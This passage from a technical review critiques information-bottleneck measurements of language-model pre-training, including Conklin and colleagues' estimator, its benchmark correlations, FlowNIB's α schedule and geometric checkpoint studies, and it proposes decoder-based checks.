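Conklin and colleagues could not compute the true bottleneck curve for a full vocabulary, so they approximate it with the line on which I(T;Y) equals I(X;T), which they note is generally a looser bound. In the earlier example with cats and dogs, the true curve started with a slope of 0.64, so a summary could be optimal with a ratio well below 1. The true curve for language should also lie below the line, because the current token leaves the next one very uncertain. A higher ratio therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is closer to optimal for the amount of information it keeps.

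They argue that the line is adequate because all the models stay far below the point where the curve flattens. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the largest they could handle, they put that point at 0.7 of the maximum, based on the observed frequencies in 300,000 sentences. This plug-in estimate is probably much too high, because at an average of 25 tokens per sentence, the sample has only about 7.5 million pairs of neighbouring tokens, compared with 2.5 billion possible pairs. It is unclear whether a better estimate would still be far above the models' values.

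The line also has a problem in principle, which the paper doesn't discuss. It follows from the data processing inequality, which requires that the activity T depend on the text only through X. This requirement fails when X is the current token, because T also depends on all the earlier tokens. In texts that alternate between two randomly chosen tokens, such as "salt moon salt moon", an activity that recorded only the previous token would fully determine the next token but carry no information about the current one, so it would lie far above the supposed bound.

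### Checks on the estimator

Conklin and colleagues say that they measure the entropy of a model's activity for a particular sample of text, and don't claim to estimate the entropy of its true distribution. They say that keeping the sample constant makes the values useful for comparisons. This reasonably addresses differences in the text, but it doesn't make the sampling error constant, because that error depends on how widely each token's activities spread, which changes during training. Different model families also divide the same text into different tokens, so the labels vary between them.

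They also repeated the analysis of the 7-billion-parameter model with 50 directions instead of 100, and with text from two other collections, Tulu (instructions and answers) and MMLU (exam questions). The exact values changed, but expansion followed by compression appeared every time. They found the same two phases in the OLMo2 models when they gave every token equal weight, however rare. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from an unlucky draw of directions, a peculiarity of C4 or a few very common tokens. But all these checks compared angles and used the same temperature rule, so they can't show whether the pattern depends on those choices.

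### Correlations with benchmarks

The study also compares the information values of 47 finished models from six families, measured on C4, with each model's average score on six benchmarks. The benchmarks cover expert knowledge, science, mathematics, reasoning and following instructions.

| Measure, for single tokens | Rank correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
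| Information about the next token | 0.08 |
| Ratio of the second to the first | 0.52 |

Better models therefore tended to have less information about the current token, as the estimator measures it, and a higher ratio. Information about the next token had no clear relationship with performance. These correlations appeared even though C4 is ordinary web text and is not specific to any of the tests. The negative correlation between performance and information about the current token also has the opposite sign from most of those that Nothnagel and Geiger found in binary networks.

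The correlations are weaker evidence than they would be from 47 independent models, because models in a family share much of their data and design. Conklin and colleagues also calculated correlations that account for the number of parameters, but better models differ in many other ways, such as the quality of their training data. The ratio didn't predict how well models follow precise instructions, with a correlation of 0.07.

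Another quantity predicted the average score better, with a correlation of 0.76. It is the information that a model's activity carries about which of two answers to the same prompt raters preferred, measured on pairs from Tulu. Conklin and colleagues point out that the preferred answers are often the more correct ones, so this measure may partly reflect whether a model can recognise a correct answer. They suggest that the ratio could help developers decide when to stop pre-training or which checkpoint to keep, but they haven't tested this.

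### A critic with a schedule

Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025), in *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation*, also reported a fitting phase and a compression phase in language models. Their method, FlowNIB, uses critics like those in MINE. They compared models that read text in both directions with models that read only from left to right. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters and were compared after further training on tasks such as recognising paraphrases.

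The phases in their charts don't come from the training of the language models. Kowsher and colleagues first finish that training and record the activity of each layer. They then train a small two-layer network on each layer's activity to maximise

α I(X;T) + (1 − α) I(T;Y),

where α starts at 1 and falls step by step to 0. At first the objective rewards only information about the input, and at the end only information about the label. A path that first keeps the input and later gives it up in favour of the label is what such a schedule asks for.

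Kowsher and colleagues' own test of the schedule supports this reading, since the speed of compression depended largely on the step size the analyst chose for α. Information about the input dropped sharply early on when α fell by 0.1 per step, but the values hardly moved when it fell by a millionth per step. The gradual exchange of input information for label information appeared at steps of about 0.001 to 0.0001, which they regard as the best setting.

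FlowNIB also divides the estimate of I(X;T) by the square of the layer's effective dimension, a measure of how many directions its activity varies in. In one large model this dimension fell from 8.73 in the first layer to 1.98 in the last, so the same amount of information would be reported as 19 times as high in the last layer. The finding that models reading in both directions hold more information may still be right, because those models had higher effective dimensions and the division therefore reduces their values more. But FlowNIB provides no independent evidence that pre-training compresses.

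### Geometry without bits

Two studies of pre-training checkpoints do not use mutual information. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measures how the activity of OLMo2 and Pythia models spreads over different directions. After a short warm-up, the activity expands in many directions, and later it concentrates along a few main ones. Prediction error falls almost steadily throughout. The study finds the same order of phases in both families at 1 billion parameters and above, across different layers, samples and text lengths, though the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model may go through further rounds of expansion and compression.

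This is good evidence that the models really change in a way that resembles expansion and compression. It could also explain the soft-binned curves without any loss of information, because activity that concentrates along a few directions has lower directional entropy. The findings don't fully agree, though, because the geometric phases appear across model sizes, whereas Conklin and colleagues found that late compression depended on the model.

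*Does Representation Matter?* (2024) calculates the entropy of activity within a prompt from a matrix of similarities, much as Wickstrøm and colleagues did for image classifiers. In one test, the prompts were 512 randomly chosen tokens. Early in the training of Pythia models, the entropy was about the same in every layer, but it fell near the final layers as training continued. Random tokens contain no pattern that would help predict the next one, so the fall can't come from keeping the useful part of these prompts and dropping the rest. It is more likely that the trained layers tend to lower entropy for prompts in general.

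### A decoder at every checkpoint

A decoder could distinguish a real loss of information about the current token from a change in the angles between activations. At each checkpoint, researchers would train a linear classifier to identify the current token from a layer's activations, using the same design and number of examples each time, and test it on new text. Its log-probabilities for the correct token give a lower bound on I(X;T) that doesn't depend on the 100 directions. If this bound stayed level while the soft-binned value fell, the token would still be easy to read from the layer, and the fall would come from the measurement. If both fell, the token would have become harder for a linear decoder to read, and the compression would be a change in the information available to the next layer.

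Running the soft estimator again on adjusted activity would show whether a shared direction is responsible. The adjustment would subtract the average activity at each checkpoint and rescale the rest to vary equally in every direction. Both steps are reversible, so they leave the true information unchanged, and a fall in the estimate that disappeared after them would have come from the geometry of the activity. Pairing tokens and activities at random at each checkpoint would give a rough measure of the sampling error and show how much of a ratio near 1 remains when the activity has no connection with the text.
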